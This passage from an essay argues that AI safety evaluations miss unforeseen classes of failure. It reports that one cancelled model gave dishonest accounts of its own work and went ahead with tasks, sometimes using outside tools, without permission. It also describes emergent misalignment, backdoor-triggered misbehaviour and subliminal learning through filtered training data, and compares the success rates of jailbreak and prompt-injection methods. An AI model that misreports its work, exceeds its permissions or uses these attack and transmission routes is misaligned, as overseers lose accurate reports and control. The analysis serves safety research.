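| Search through a tree of possible prompts | yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting of one prompt | yes | 7.66% (partial run) | 4.70% (partial run) | not run |
| One persuasive rewording | no | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play | no | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

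Someone who tried only the fixed disguises would have concluded that Opus 4.8 resisted more than 99.8% of attacks. The newest model, Fable 5.1, was the least robust on the two methods used against all three models, so test results for one version may not hold for the next. The size of the difference is uncertain because the attacks on Fable 5.1 came from a newer attacking model.

Fable 5 also gave no answer to 44% of the prompts in these two sets, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. Among the prompts that each model answered, the tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. The difference for persuasion remained large, with success rates of 0.7% against Fable 5 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1.

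The judges saw only answers that an earlier scorer had flagged, so the study may have missed some successes. Franco read only small samples of the confirmed cases. The tests also left out the monitoring and other protections that a finished product might have.

Adaptive tests of prompt injection show a similar difference. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences for a small Qwen model. Averaged across the defences, the most successful fixed attack on each worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. But the fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, so the choice of cases probably explains part of the gap.

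Adaptive testing covers many more prompts than a fixed test suite, but people still choose the methods and the harms to test for. Franco's four methods all came from earlier papers, and the requests belonged to ten categories drawn up in advance.

### Failures without an attacker

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow task could make it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. When they asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and the original model never did.

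The researchers called this emergent misalignment. They found it by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. For comparison, they trained another model on the same code, but in these examples the user asked for insecure code for a security class. This model did not become misaligned, so the effect depended on the apparent intention behind the code.

A standard jailbreak suite would probably have missed the problem, because the model still refused most harmful requests. The team also trained a version that misbehaved only when its backdoor was triggered, so ordinary questions would not reveal the misbehavior either.

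Other groups soon reproduced the effect. In June 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. Researchers at OpenAI found it in a reasoning model trained by rewarding wrong answers. They found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it.

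Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in July 2025, undermines another safeguard, the filtering of training data. Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher, after filtering out anything undesirable. In one experiment, the team told a teacher that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment could also pass from teacher to student through numbers, even after the team removed ones with bad associations, such as 666.

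The effect generally required the teacher and student to start from the same model, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose both start with the same weights, and training the teacher changes them by a small amount *d*. Let *J* describe how small changes in the weights affect the outputs on the student's training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. A small training step of size *η* towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by

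*s* = *η* *Jᵀ* *J* *d*

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is therefore

*d* · *s* = *η* ‖*Jd*‖²

The training step moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, whatever the training text is about. Someone reading the text would find nothing suspicious.

Simon Schrodi and colleagues later reproduced subliminal learning and traced most of it to a small share of tokens, those where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. They also found that rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. It may therefore be rare in practice, but a developer who relied on filtering would not have known to check for it.

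### The argument from unconceived alternatives

In these cases, earlier evaluation suites missed whole classes of failure that already affected the models they tested. Current suites still test mainly for failures that someone has already described, so they probably miss some classes too.

The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford made a similar argument about science in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. This method is reliable only if the true theory is among those they have considered. Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted.

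One of Stanford's examples is Darwin's theory of heredity, in which tiny particles from all over a parent's body gather in its reproductive cells. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both had developed from the same inherited material.

A developer who concludes that a model is safe because it passed every test is also ruling out possibilities on a list. The argument is stronger for evaluations in one respect, because an overlooked failure only has to occur in a case the tests don't cover, while an overlooked theory has to explain all the existing evidence.

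Some of Stanford's critics argue that modern science has many more researchers, who are less likely to overlook a good alternative. Stanford replied that research funding and peer review now favour conventional ideas. AI testing has also grown quickly, but many suites draw on the same published attacks, so the number of ideas tested has grown more slowly than the number of suites.

The argument relies on a few known cases, which people remember because they were surprising. It supports the conclusion that evaluations miss some failures, but does not show how many or how serious they are. Subliminal learning, for instance, may matter much less than prompt injection.

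### Do other safeguards fill the gap?

Developers also use open-ended testing, in which experts try whatever they like, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for successful attacks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks, most of them from bounty entrants and testers at government AI institutes rather than from academic papers. This confirms that these testers find attacks that a test suite based on the literature would lack. But 19 of the 28 disguised their text with ciphers, which researchers had described in 2023, so most were new instances of a known idea.

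A bounty also defines what counts as success. In a 2024 Anthropic bounty, entrants had to get a model to answer ten forbidden questions. They could use any prompts, but would have earned nothing for discovering emergent misalignment. Experts with no fixed goal are more likely to notice something odd, as Betley's team did, but this helps only if they can report it and someone follows it up.

People had foreseen some of these attack classes. Many-shot jailbreaking, for example, had forerunners in 2023. The failure there was mainly in not turning a known idea into a test, rather than in not imagining it. That is easier to fix, but the earlier test suites were still incomplete. Emergent misalignment was harder to foresee. Before publishing, Betley's team asked other researchers to rate a list of possible results, and those researchers found the real ones very surprising.

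Layered safeguards can stop failures that nobody foresaw. Suppose a model and a separate filter each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks because they learned from similar examples, 10% get through. A new class of attack is likely to cause shared mistakes, since it breaks an assumption that both may depend on. Limits on what a model can do, such as those David C recommends, are more dependable because they apply whatever the cause of the failure.

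Evaluations can also work well enough to stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*), which it had planned to launch in October. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but internal tests showed that it was less honest about what it had or hadn't done and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

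This is strong evidence that evaluations are more than a formality, because OpenAI gave up a more capable model because of its own tests. It is weak evidence that the tests are complete, because researchers had worried about deception for years and OpenAI already had a name for the other problem, "scope authorization". However, the tests did not have to identify why the model had become worse. A test for dishonest reports can catch dishonesty even if nobody has thought of its cause, as long as the model is dishonest during the test.
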